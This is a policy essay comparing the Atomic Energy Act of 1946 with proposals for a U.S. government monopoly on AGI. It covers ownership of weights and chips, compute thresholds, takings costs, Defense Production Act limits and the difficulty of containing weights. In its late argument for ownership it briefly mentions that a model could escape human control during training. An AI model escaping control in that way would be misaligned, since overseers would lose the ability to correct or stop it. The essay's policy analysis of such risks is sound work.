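# A State Monopoly on AGI Modeled on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

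## What the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put in government hands

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Under a state monopoly on AGI, only the government could own the most capable AI systems, and anyone else who built one would be committing a crime. Some people who favor such a monopoly model it on the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. In that act, the U.S. Congress made a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the sole owner of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the United States and of nearly every plant that could produce them. Congress also made most knowledge about atomic weapons and atomic power secret by law. The act is often called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor, Brien McMahon of Connecticut. It kept its original form until 1954, when Congress revised it to bring private companies into nuclear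 power.

### Two bills

The Army built the first atomic bombs through the Manhattan Project, largely under the President's war powers, but a peacetime program would need a statute. Two lawyers working for the War Department, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, had a draft ready before the bombing of Hiroshima. On 3 October 1945, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill that grew out of it.

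The May-Johnson bill would also have created a civilian commission, so the fight over it was less clearly between civilians and soldiers than McMahon made it sound. Critics were alarmed by who would hold power day to day. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts that a full-time administrator and a deputy would have run the agency, and that in some circumstances the President could have given those jobs to military officers. May at first allowed only one day of hearings, with witnesses close to the War Department. Manhattan Project scientists, including Leo Szilard, Edward Condon and Harold Urey, protested, lobbied in Washington, and won a second day. Szilard and a colleague used it to warn that such strict rules would keep young scientists out of the field. President Truman eventually withdrew his support for the bill.

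McMahon's own bill, which he introduced that December, had five full-time civilian commissioners and treated research liberally. In February 1946, news broke that Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Canada, had defected and that Canadian authorities had arrested 22 people. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, told senators in a closed session that the British physicist Alan Nunn May had passed information about the project to Soviet agents. The more conservative members then toughened the bill. Its section on "Dissemination of Information" became one on "Control of Information", and the armed forces gained a liaison committee.

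The museum considers the result a success for the scientists, with looser limits on sharing knowledge. The historian Alex Wellerstein is more reserved. In *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry on The President and the Bomb, a website about presidential control of nuclear weapons, Wellerstein writes that last-minute changes thwarted some of the scientists' goals and cites the heavy punishments for spreading secrets. The final text supports Wellerstein's view. The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on 1 June 1946, the House passed its version by 265 to 79 on 20 July, and Truman signed the compromise on 1 August.

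### Ownership: sections 4 and 5

Section 4 of the Act made it a crime for anyone but the AEC to own a plant for producing fissionable material. This material included plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 235, and any other material that the AEC determined could release substantial energy in a nuclear chain reaction. The ban also applied to the rest of the government, including the Army, because section 18 defined a "person" to include every federal agency except the AEC.

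The one exemption let a laboratory keep a facility that was useful for research if, in the AEC's opinion, its potential output was too low to yield enough material for a bomb within "a reasonable period of time". The exemption therefore depended on what the facility could do, whatever its owner intended. Congress also required a license to make, transfer or acquire production equipment, or any important component that a manufacturer had designed especially for such equipment, again with an exemption for research.

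Section 5 gave the AEC title to all fissionable material under American jurisdiction, existing or future. A private person could hold some with the AEC's permission but could not own it. Congress promised to pay anyone who had owned such material, or who later produced it lawfully in privately financed research, the just compensation that the Constitution requires when the government takes private property. The AEC set the amount, and an owner who thought it too low received half at once and could sue for the rest.

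Sixty days after the law took effect, it became a crime to possess fissionable material without authorization, to import or export it, or to take part in producing it abroad. The ordinary maximum penalty was five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. For an offender who meant to injure the United States, the maximum was death, which a court could impose only if the jury recommended it.

The AEC could lend the fissionable material it owned, free or for a charge, to researchers, to doctors for therapy and to licensed users, always in amounts too small for a bomb. Congress required it to distribute enough for "widespread independent research and development activity", as far as practicable. The AEC had to take material back from any borrower who ignored its safety standards or used the material for a purpose other than the one stated in the application.

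### Permission: sections 5, 6 and 7

Congress left uranium and thorium, which the Act calls source materials, largely in private hands but controlled their movement. Nobody could transfer, receive or export more than a trivial quantity of mined ore without a license. The AEC could also buy ore at guaranteed prices, or condemn supplies and pay for them, and the government reserved the uranium and thorium in public lands. The detailed rules took effect on 31 March 1947, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Second Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1947). Radioactive byproducts, which were useful in medicine and research but not in bombs, moved more freely. By July 1947 the AEC was sending more than 100 shipments of radioisotopes a month to hospitals and other research institutions.

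Section 7 set a deliberately slow procedure for licensing civilian uses of atomic energy. When the AEC judged that an industrial or commercial use had become practical, it had to send the President a report estimating the social, political, economic and international effects. The President passed the report to Congress with recommendations. The AEC then had to wait 90 days while Congress was in session (recesses of more than three days did not count) before issuing the first license. During that time, Congress could forbid the activity. Research and medical therapy needed no such license.

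The U.S. Congress wanted competition among the licensees. Licenses were nonexclusive and revocable, and the AEC had to refuse or attach conditions to any license that might foster a private monopoly. But section 7 also barred licenses for any activity that produced fissionable material in the process, with narrow exceptions for research and for work in the AEC's own plants. A reactor running on ordinary uranium produces plutonium, which is fissionable, so the Act left very little room for a private power station, even after the ninety-day wait.

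Under section 6, which covered weapons, even the AEC had to obtain the President's express consent at least once a year to develop and produce bombs. The President could order it to deliver weapons to the armed forces, or could authorize the forces to make their own.

### Secrecy: section 10

Congress created a new legal category, restricted data. It covered all data about the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, or the use of that material to produce power, except for data the AEC decided it could publish without harming national defense. Lawyers later called such information "born secret" because the definition applied no matter who discovered a fact or whether an official had marked it secret.

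The penalties depended on the state of mind of the person who disclosed restricted data:

| State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Intent to injure the United States | Death or life imprisonment, if the jury recommended it; otherwise 20 years and $20,000 |
| Intent to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | 20 years and $20,000 |
| Reason to believe the data would serve either end | 10 years and $10,000 |

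Acquiring the data or destroying records that contained it carried the same top penalties if done with the same intent. Disclosing restricted data was not a crime under section 10 if the person had neither the intent nor reason to foresee the harm, and no prosecution could begin without the Attorney General's express direction. The AEC could also ask a court under section 16 for an injunction against someone who was about to break the law.

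Before the AEC could hire anyone, or a contractor or licensee could show anyone restricted data, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had to report on that person's "character, associations, and loyalty." For contractors' and licensees' people, the AEC then also had to decide that access would not endanger national security. Veterans of the Manhattan Project could keep working while the FBI completed its checks.

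The rules for foreigners were stricter. The AEC could not exchange information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective international safeguards existed. This excluded even Britain and Canada, which had been partners in the wartime project.

Parts of the scientists' original bill survived in the Act. Section 10 itself committed the AEC to encouraging the spread of scientific and technical information, and section 3 forbade it to add secrecy terms to research contracts beyond what the law already required. The Act left the AEC to decide how to reconcile these provisions with a definition of restricted data that covered nearly all the applied science of atomic energy.

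### Patents: section 11

A patent application has to describe an invention fully enough for a skilled person to copy it, and the patent office publishes the description when it grants the patent. In *Patents and Atomic Energy*, an article from the year after the Act, Newman and Miller present this as a direct conflict between security and private property. They dismiss permanently secret patents as absurd, since nobody could sensibly litigate one. James Newman had been counsel to the Senate committee behind the bill, and the article plainly takes the committee's side. Its evidence still reflects badly on the House, which at one stage adopted a substitute with no secrecy provisions for atomic inventions while voting for the death penalty for leaks.

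Congress adopted the Senate's version, which abolished patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones with compensation. If an invention had other uses, its patent remained valid only for those. Nuclear researchers could build and use patented devices in their work without infringing. Patents on civilian atomic energy survived, but the AEC could declare one "affected with the public interest". Licensed users could then practice the invention for a royalty, which the AEC would set if the parties could not agree. Anyone who made an invention useful for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material had to report it to the AEC within sixty days, unless a patent application already described it.

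This is sweeping on paper, but Newman and Miller thought the practical loss was small. Their reasoning holds up for equipment with no other use. An inventor could not legally build a uranium-separation device without a license or sell one to anybody but the government, so a patent on it was worth little beyond the compensation the Act provided. The high-vacuum pump was a harder case because many industries used it. Its maker kept the patent rights for other uses, but the AEC could license a rival to make pumps for its plants, and somebody would then have to work out how much the first maker had lost. Newman and Miller expected such cases to be "difficult and vexatious".

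### Who ran the system

Five commissioners headed the AEC. The President appointed them with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. After an initial two-year period, they served staggered five-year terms. They could hold no other job. The President also appointed a general manager to run daily operations. Four divisions handled research, production, engineering and military application, and only the military application division had to be led by a military officer.

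Two committees advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The General Advisory Committee had nine civilian members, who could advise on scientific and technical questions but could not block anything. According to the AEC's *Initial Report of the Commission* (1947), the committee's first members included the physicists Enrico Fermi, I. I. Rabi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom the others chose as chairman. The Military Liaison Committee, which began with three Army and three Navy officers, had more leverage. The AEC had to keep it fully informed about military matters, and if it objected to a decision, the Secretary of War or of the Navy could take the dispute to the President, who had the final say.

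Each year the President decided how much fissionable material the AEC would produce and whether it could go on making weapons. According to Wellerstein's The President and the Bomb, the AEC kept custody of almost all the finished bombs under Truman, out of fear that the military might use them prematurely, and the armed forces held nearly all of them from Eisenhower onward. The Act doesn't specify who may order the use of a bomb.

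Congress oversaw the program through a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives. No more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party. All atomic legislation went to the committee. It could subpoena witnesses, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to keep it "fully and currently informed". These powers made it an unusually strong oversight body. In July 1947 the AEC told Congress that it was leaving important parts of the program out of its public report and discussing them with the Joint Committee instead, in secret sessions when they concerned weapons. Other members of Congress and the voters had to trust those eighteen people to ask the right questions. The courts were another check, because ordinary judicial review of federal agencies applied to the AEC from the day the Act passed.

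### Section 9 and the contractors

Much less property changed ownership than sections 4 and 5 might suggest. Section 9 directed the President to transfer to the AEC the atomic property that the United States already owned. Truman's executive order, which took effect at midnight on 31 December 1946, moved the Manhattan Project's plants, weapons, technical records, patents and contracts from the Army to the AEC.

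Before the Act, the government already owned all the production plants on the Atomic Energy Commission's list of its principal installations. It also owned every laboratory on the list except the University of California's Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, which remained outside government ownership apart from certain buildings and equipment. According to testimony before the Senate committee, the government already held the patent rights to the project's principal inventions as well. Private firms mainly lost the chance to enter the field later on their own account.

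Contractors kept doing the work. Just before the transfer, the Manhattan Project had about 5,000 direct employees, while the contractors running its installations had more than 50,000. The AEC continued this practice of contractor operation, in which private firms or universities run facilities that the government owns. By mid-1947 it had more than 100 contractors and said it ran none of its "major production and research programs" directly.

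Hanford shows how the arrangement worked. The site covered nearly 400,000 acres in Washington State and had reactors that turned uranium into plutonium and chemical plants that separated the plutonium out. The General Electric Company took over its operation in September 1946, a few months before the AEC began operating. The company's managers and engineers ran the site, but the government owned the reactors and all the plutonium they produced, and the President set the amount to be made each year. Under section 4, a production contract had to forbid subcontracting without the AEC's approval, and the operator had to file reports, accept frequent inspections and follow the AEC's safety and security rules. Under section 10, the operator had to promise in writing to keep restricted data from any employee the FBI had not investigated.

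The AEC could also replace the company running a plant while the government kept ownership. In May 1947 the Carbide & Carbon Chemicals Corporation, which already ran one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took over a second from the Tennessee Eastman Corporation, which reduced overhead. At Hanford the AEC kept General Electric. The technical report *Four years at Hanford* (1951) states that the rate of plutonium production under the company had roughly tripled by the end of 1950. The two sides then extended the contract for another five years, to June 1956, according to Physics Today's *Plutonium Production* (1951).

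## What the same monopoly would mean for AI, and who has proposed it

To copy the Act, Congress would first have to decide what to treat as the equivalent of fissionable material. The two candidates are model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and the specialized chips used to train it. Plutonium was dangerous, hard to make and easy to count, but neither weights nor chips have all three properties. Weights are dangerous because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, but they can be copied as easily as any other large file. Chips are scarce and countable, but a chip is harmless by itself and has many ordinary uses. In that respect chips resemble uranium ore, which Congress left in private hands and tracked with licenses. The closest equivalent of the Act would therefore have the government own the weights of frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time)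 and license the movement of chips.

The production plants would be the large clusters of chips on which companies train those models, and only the new commission could own them. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a cluster can train a frontier model one month and serve ordinary customers the next, whereas a uranium-separation plant had no other use. Congress would have to either take over data centers that mostly do other work or settle for regulation, leaving the owners in place but forbidding them to train frontier models.

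The AI version of the Act's exemption for small research facilities would be a limit on computing. A recurring figure is 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. President Biden used it in a 2023 order on reporting, which President Trump revoked in January 2025 (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). Senator Josh Hawley used it in a 2025 bill on testing, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket.

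The AEC could take back the fissionable material it lent, but an AI commission that lent out a model's files could not take back the copies borrowers made. It would have to offer supervised access instead. Researchers and businesses would send requests to a model on the government's machines, and the commission could limit the kinds of request or cut off anyone who broke the terms. For most users, this would feel much like using a commercial model today.

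Contractor operation would be the easiest part of the 1946 model to apply to AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would keep training and running models for a fee, but the government would own the clusters and weights, as it owned the reactors when General Electric ran Hanford. The Energy Department, the AEC's successor, still uses this arrangement. Poneman (2024), a former deputy secretary of energy, writes in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* that companies and universities run 17 national laboratories for the department, and that some 14,000 federal officials supervise, "at least theoretically", more than 95,000 contractors.

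An AGI monopoly might need to give its scientific advisers more power than the AEC's had in 1946, when they could not block anything. Hastings-Woodhouse, who designs a government-only AGI project without endorsing one, would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or refuse the training of each new model.

### Three hard cases

If a university had 1,000 training chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (a plausible figure for a chip of the early 2020s), it would need about eight years to perform 10^26 operations. Such a university looks like the small laboratory Congress had in mind. With 20,000 chips, it would need about five months and would no longer be exempt.

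But better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so Hastings-Woodhouse prefers to measure "effective compute", which counts those gains as well as the operations. As of 2025, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold. To account for better algorithms, a monopoly law would have to lower its limit on raw operations over time, so the university could lose its exemption even if it bought no more chips.

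Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would be harder to bring under a monopoly. If an AI law copied section 5 and gave the government ownership of every existing model over the limit, a hospital that had lawfully downloaded one the year before would now possess it illegally. The government would own the hospital's copy, but thousands of identical copies would remain elsewhere. It is also unclear whether the government would owe just compensation to the developer who gave the model away or to everyone who downloaded it. Congress could exempt models that were already public, but then the monopoly would cover only models better than the best public ones. Either choice would meet organized resistance. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter in favor of open weights, and by 3 August more than 270 had signed, according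 to *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026).

Suppose that one firm lawfully trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and a second firm adds 3 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26. Only the second firm would have broken the law, though it did about a quarter of the training. People could at least follow this rule, and it resembles the 1946 law, which let a person own natural uranium but not enrich it. But if the second firm improves the model with better software around it instead of more training, the operation count doesn't change. Congress could define the limit by what a model can do, but developers sometimes don't foresee their own model's new abilities, so an owner might break the law without knowing it. A fair statute would need an intermediate step in which the owner reports the change and the government takes title and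 pays. Hawley's bill deals with part of this problem by counting anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system as a developer and by letting the Secretary of Energy redefine "advanced" through a rule that Congress approves.

### Arrangements that are not a monopoly

Several other proposals get the name "nationalization", or something close to it, but leave private companies free to build frontier AI.

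| Arrangement | Who owns frontier AI | May a private firm build it? |
|---|---|---|
| State monopoly | The government | No, it is a crime |
| Licensing | Private firms | Yes, with permission |
| Public project alongside private rivals | Both | Yes |
| Public shareholding | Private firms, with the public as part-owner | Yes |

*On the Need for an AI Public Option*, published on Schneier on Security, recommends a public project, partly because state control of private enterprise is "anathema" in American political culture. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's "public AI" is similar. According to the passages of *The National Security Case for Public AI* quoted in Glenn K. Lockwood's notes, the government would own some computing, data and models, and regulate private firms like utilities.

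In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A public fund would hold the shares, and ordinary Americans would get voting rights, board seats and dividends. The public would own half of each large company, but the plan would not stop a new firm from training a frontier model.

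Within days President Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as a "partnership". Lichtenberg reports a Cato Institute estimate that the administration already holds stakes in about 20 private companies, so "anathema" seems too strong. In *What AI nationalization could really look like*, the economist Samuel Hammond told Ufberg that buying the leading companies outright is implausible, but that there is a plausible case for sharing their gains through a public fund. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) instead proposes spreading shares in private AGI companies widely across the world, partly to lower the risk that a government seizes them.

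### Who has invoked 1946

Charles Jennings, who used to run an AI company, made the best-known case for such a monopoly in *There's Only One Way To Control AI*, a 2023 Politico essay that Portside reprinted. He wanted to "nationalize key parts of AI", meaning the world's most advanced models, which he called AI's nuclear reactors. A "Humane AI Commission" of experts, as apolitical as possible, would run them, and the President would announce the plan within 100 days of the 2025 inauguration. Jennings called this "the Truman option" and rejected three alternatives. He argued that a pause would mostly help China, that leaving AI to the market would be like Truman entrusting nuclear bombs to Westinghouse, and that ordinary regulation would be too slow, though he still wanted export controls, reporting rules and watermarks on deepfakes.

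The essay gives little legal detail. Jennings doesn't say how to identify an advanced model, how much to pay for one, or whether building another would be a crime. In the line about Westinghouse, Jennings also overlooks that Truman's government kept ownership but still had contractors such as General Electric do the work.

By June 2026, Ufberg reports, Jennings had changed his position and wanted a system like the Food and Drug Administration's, in which companies would keep their models but experts would have to approve the most powerful ones before release. In 2023 he had warned that this type of approval scheme would make it much harder for small companies to use AI.

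In the Boston Review essay *To Whom Does the World Belong?*, Hartley (2024) picked up Jennings's comparison and asked whether private companies should hold patents on AI at all. This borrows less from the Act and matches section 11, in which Congress abolished patents on atomic weapons but left many civilian patents alone.

*Who should hold the keys?* (Berger 2026) describes a podcast conversation in which the filmmaker Marshall Herskovitz raised the Act. Herskovitz said that private companies did much of the building after 1946 too, but under federal control, and that the United States still led the world. In Berger's account, Herskovitz never asks for government ownership. Berger replies that the Soviet Union and Britain started atomic power plants first, in 1954 and 1956. That counts against the claim about leading the world, at least for electricity, but it is weak evidence against state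 ownership because the Soviet and British governments owned their plants too.

Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs introduced the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, on 27 July 2026. It would set up a program to test advanced AI for nuclear dangers under the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the weapons stockpile. Two things in the bill come from atomic law. The testing would happen in the national laboratories, and the list of "AI nuclear incidents" includes a model generating restricted data, as Deseret News (2026) reports from the text. Developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years would have to give the testers secure access, according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The Energy Department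 would report to Congress every year for seven years.

None of this involves ownership. The sponsors promise to protect companies' trade secrets. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told Deseret News that the bill is research and doesn't put guardrails on AI.

Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* comes closer. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. The Energy Department would also draft options for oversight, "including potential nationalization", in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise, but the bill would not order a takeover. Meanwhile, a provision of the U.S. Code, *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration*, allows the National Nuclear Security Administration, the AEC's most direct successor, to spend its AI money only on its nuclear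 security missions.

### Nationalization without the 1946 model

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took questions on X around the start of March 2026 and said he felt the threat of attempted nationalization behind many of them. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes him as saying he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He added that this didn't seem very likely "on the current trajectory" and that a close partnership mattered. He did not say that private AGI should be illegal. Later that spring he was pitching officials on a government stake in AI companies, which Lichtenberg notes is close to what Sanders proposed.

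Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, warns that an industry that boasts of destroying white-collar jobs and also refuses to work with the military is inviting nationalization. In June he said he had been telling other chief executives this for six months.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman does want a takeover. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. When readers took the column for a bailout plan, he answered in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. That is much harsher than the 1946 Act, in which Congress promised just compensation even for plutonium. The legal basis for the takeover would be the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry for national defense.

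### From danger to ownership

The case for a state monopoly is that advanced AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, its owners answer to shareholders, and regulation cannot keep up with it, so the state must own it.

Jennings relies mostly on a story to show that AI is dangerous. In 2014 a colleague showed NeuralEye, their company's vision system, a photo of his son. The system ranked the father third among 14,000 faces, though nobody had taught it to look for family resemblance, and the engineer who wrote the algorithm couldn't explain how it had done so. The story is good evidence that AI can surprise its makers, but it isn't evidence that AI can kill millions. Better support comes from Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, as Ackerman reports. This is one person's estimate, but a much smaller figure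 would still justify the comparison in scale.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, accepts that the risks are serious but objects to comparing AI to nuclear weapons. A president who launches a missile causes harm directly, whereas the head of an AI company releases a model that other people later misuse on a large scale. Gibbons quotes two experts who say the nuclear world has "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability.

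Supporters of a monopoly can reasonably reply that most of the 1946 Act covers who may make, hold and borrow material, with very little about launching bombs, and that a monopoly would end public release. They have more trouble with Gibbons's point that the analogy usefully draws attention to how much power single individuals hold. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei make decisions that could affect millions of people, and so does a president with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. A monopoly would move decisions about AI from a handful of executives to a government that already has nuclear weapons.

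Jennings asks whether AI's controllers should answer to billionaires or to citizens, and public money did pay for much of the underlying research. But Jennings also wants the commission to be apolitical, and Hartley praises the AEC for its insulation from day-to-day politics. The more insulated a commission is, the less directly it answers to citizens. Sanders's fund would change whom the companies answer to without closing the field to others. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, fears government ownership more than private greed, and warns in Fortune (2026) of a state that uses AI to watch Americans and reward approved behavior.

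Jennings is more convincing about the pace of regulation. Three years after the essay, Trump's June 2026 order only asked companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day review, and they could decline. But regulation has lacked a willing Congress, and a monopoly would need the same Congress to pass a far bigger law. Jennings also argues that lawmakers can't write rules for systems that nobody understands. He had complete access to NeuralEye's code, data and patents and never learned how it matched the boy to his father. Owning the models wouldn't make them any easier for a commission to understand, but the commission could stop a project without first writing a rule, which is a real advantage.

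The arguments about danger, shareholders and slow regulators are not enough to justify government ownership. Supporters also need to show that strong control of private owners would fail, and people who draw on nuclear history often conclude that it would work. Poneman thinks it is too late for governments to monopolize AI, since the talent, inventions and money are in private hands, and recommends the 1954 Act as a model. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) also recommends it, because under the 1954 law private companies built reactors and a federal agency regulated them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would treat AI like nuclear materials, with hazard levels and outside examiners. A House bill from July 2026 would let the government order a dangerous model shut down without taking it from its owner, according to Politico's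 *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

The best remaining argument for government ownership is that a model could be stolen or escape human control before its release, even during training, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out. Jennings now favors requiring approval at release, which would be too late to prevent this. Inspectors with the power to halt training might act in time, if the company let them see what was happening and stopped when told to. A supporter of monopoly has to believe that a company racing its rivals would hide things from the inspectors or stall them, and that a government racing China would behave better.

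## Whether the government could take over frontier AI and keep others out

### Legal authority

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which would not let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Ackerman wants to use the same 1950 law for a takeover. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that the act's first title gives the President two powers. The President can put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, a power agencies use routinely. The President can also make a company accept a contract, or allocate materials, services and facilities. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and it is unclear whether the law can force a company to supply something it doesn't already make.

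Neither power lets the government take ownership. The original Act did let the President requisition property, but Congress let that part of the law expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Constitution doesn't give the President that power either. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even to keep weapons production going during a war.

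Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, doubt that the Defense Production Act would support even much milder measures, such as licensing AI models or classifying AI research. They conclude that a president who used it this way would be too likely to lose in court. Congress wrote the law to increase the supply of things the military needs, whereas licensing restricts supply. A president could argue that advanced chips are a "scarce material" under the Act, but could hardly argue the same of model weights, since anyone who has them can copy them.

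They also expect the major questions doctrine to be an obstacle to a government takeover. Under this doctrine, courts require clear permission from Congress before an agency settles a matter of great economic or political importance. In 2022 the Supreme Court relied on it to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power plants away from coal, a smaller step than closing the AI industry to private firms.

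A monopoly would need a statute, because only Congress can make private development a federal crime and appropriate the money to pay the owners. The Defense Production Act is temporary, and most of its powers were due to lapse on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. But the Trump administration was still invoking it in October to raise fuel production, CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

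The government can still use weak legal authority as a threat. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if Anthropic gave in first. Anthropic didn't give in, and by the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped the idea and moved to label the company a supply chain risk, according to Lawfare.

Congress could copy most of the 1946 Act, but probably not its protection of commissioners against removal at will. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down similar protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) describe in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The Court reasoned that the agency exercises executive power and must answer to the President. The same reasoning would probably apply to an AI commission that enforced a ban on private models.

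The commission would also have to move faster than agencies normally do. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for White House review of a proposed rule, 30 to 60 days for public comment, and up to 90 more for review of the final rule. Together these steps could take about eight months, not counting drafting. A monopoly would avoid some of this delay because the best models would be public property, and rules about public property and contracts are exempt from the usual comment procedure. But the commission would still have to limit the size of models private developers could train, and revise the limit as algorithms improved. Congress would need to exempt those rules from these procedures too.

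### The price

If Congress passed such a law and bought Anthropic, a reasonable first estimate of the price would be roughly $1.75 trillion. American courts usually measure just compensation by market value at the time of the taking, and that was the company's value at the end of 19 November 2026, the day it listed its shares, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

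The Manhattan Project cost roughly $2 billion, or a little under $40 billion in today's money. Buying Anthropic alone would cost more than 40 times as much. The gap is smaller relative to the size of the economy, but still large. The Manhattan Project cost less than 1 percent of American output in 1945, while Anthropic's first-day value was between 5 and 6 percent of current annual output.

Compensation would depend heavily on the date of the taking. Fortune reported that the shares fell below their offer price of $83 within a week, which implies a value under $1.5 trillion, and that by 4 December they were about 45 percent above that price, which implies about $2.2 trillion. Owners and the government would therefore have strong reason to dispute which date to use.

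Even the higher figure covers only one company. A monopoly would also have to include OpenAI, Google's AI division and every other American firm at the frontier, some of which are parts of larger businesses and have no separate share price. The figure also excludes the cost of building new clusters and running existing ones. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The government would have to honor those contracts, renegotiate them or compensate the suppliers. In return, it would acquire a business with $17 billion in quarterly revenue that was running at an operating loss.

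Researchers might also leave after the purchase, and the government can't make them stay. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard raises the problem of tacit knowledge, skill that people have but haven't written down, which the government wouldn't get by buying weights and chips. Contractor operation would help, because researchers could keep the same employer and perhaps the same pay, but many would lose the shares that now reward them.

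Congress could try to pay less by taking only the weights, or by banning private training without taking anything. But the weights are most of what an AI company has to sell, so a court might award nearly as much for them as for the whole company. If Congress chose a ban, the owners would have to argue that it went so far that it amounted to a taking, and owners usually lose such cases. They would certainly sue. xAI has already challenged a California law that requires disclosures about training data, arguing that it takes the company's trade secrets without compensation. A federal court refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that the required disclosures threatened any secrets, and xAI appealed, according to Lawfare. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, cites the Takings Clause against Sanders's plan to take half of each large company's stock.

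None of this came up on a comparable scale in 1946. The property that Truman transferred to the AEC under section 9 already belonged to the government.

### Keeping others out

The comparison with fissionable material works surprisingly well for the supply of chips. According to Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the controlled dual-use goods of the nuclear trade each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in AI chip production have between one and three. Belfield also estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Such a run would be hard to hide, and an inspector could count the chips or send them coded challenges to check whether they were being used for an undeclared job.

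All this depends on frontier training continuing to need huge amounts of computing power at a few sites. Belfield accepts that the case would weaken if developers found much more efficient algorithms or learned to spread training across many sites.

Model weights are harder to contain than plutonium. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft as it would with plutonium. The thief needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than it took to train it. Algorithms are even harder to contain because a researcher can memorize an important one.

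A government might guard model weights better than companies do. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from RAND, a research organization, and reports that in 2024 no AI company met the third level, at which a developer could probably stop criminal syndicates or disloyal employees. But the Army had far more control over the Manhattan Project's staff than any AI company has over its own, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, still gave the Soviet Union a description of the project's most important design, the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949, when American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date.

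The Act could not have prevented that theft, which took place before it passed. It did slow the official flow of knowledge to Britain, whose scientists had worked on the bomb and whose government believed it had been promised continued cooperation. This did not stop Britain from becoming a nuclear state. Its ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952. Full cooperation on weapons resumed only in 1958.

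Mark and Scher give a more favorable account of nuclear secrecy. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, but there are no widely publicized reports of a private group having one, and Mark and Scher suggest that the rules on restricted data may have contributed to this indirectly. Perhaps they did, but the difficulty of getting plutonium or enriched uranium also explains the record, and that difficulty doesn't apply to an AI model, which can be copied as a file.

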